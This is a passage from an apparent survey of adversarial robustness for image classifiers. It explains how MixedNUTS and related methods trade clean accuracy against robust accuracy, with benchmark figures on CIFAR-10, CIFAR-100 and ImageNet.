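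Wang and colleagues also report the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower of the two accuracies. It is 32.8% for MAIL and 36.0% for ADR, which reverses the ranking. Combining the accuracies into a single number always requires a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, and users can make that judgement themselves when the two are reported separately.

### Combining an accurate and a robust classifier

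Instead of making one network do both jobs, a mixture combines an ordinary network with a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, add up the two networks' class probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × ordinary + α × robust.

The weight α must be at least one half. Under attack, the ordinary network is often almost 100% confident in a wrong class, and that class would always be the final prediction if the ordinary network had more than half of the weight.

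MixedNUTS treats the ordinary network's answer as completely certain, so that its chosen class gets a probability of 1. The robust network can then overrule it only if the robust network's preferred class leads the ordinary network's choice by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.67. Two invented examples, both of a cat, show how this works:

- The image is unaltered. The ordinary network correctly answers "cat", while the robust one gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. Its lead of 0.2 is too small, so the mixture answers "cat".
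- An attacker has altered the image. The ordinary network answers "dog", while the robust one gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10. Its lead of 0.75 is large enough, and the mixture again answers "cat".

This works only if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many robust networks, even when they compared correct predictions under attack with wrong ones on clean images. MixedNUTS strengthens the pattern by transforming the robust network's scores with a formula that has three adjustable parameters. Neither network needs further training. An earlier method, adaptive smoothing, instead trains a third network to set the weights for each input.

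The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The single networks were the most robust ones available before MixedNUTS:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single robust network | 93.27% / 71.07% | 75.22% / 42.67% | – |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% / 68.06% | 85.21% / 38.72% | – |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% / 69.71% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy by 7.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.9. Adaptive smoothing raises clean accuracy by 10.0 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.0. On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy has less room to improve, MixedNUTS raises it by 1.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.4.

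Mixtures come closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model on all three l∞ benchmarks in VanillaBench, with gaps of 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 10.9 on CIFAR-100 and 9.5 on ImageNet. Bunzel credits the CIFAR-10 result to MixedNUTS, but the figure matches the clean accuracy of adaptive smoothing. The CIFAR-10 gap is only 0.11 points when the reference is a single WideResNet, which has a similar architecture. The ordinary network inside the mixture would be a more natural reference, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that robustness barely reduces accuracy.

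A mixture has to run two networks for every prediction. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid this by averaging weights instead of outputs. They train one network on clean images and another of the same architecture on attacked ones. In the later stages of training, both networks periodically restart from a single running average of their weights, and this average is the final classifier.

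Another approach is to start from an accurate network and change as little of it as possible. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, first find the roughly 5% of weights to which the adversarial loss is most sensitive, then train only those weights on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, this gave 3.0 points more clean accuracy and 2.8 points more accuracy under PGD than LoRA, which adapts a large network by training a small number of added weights. It also produced a more robust network than adversarial training of all the weights did.
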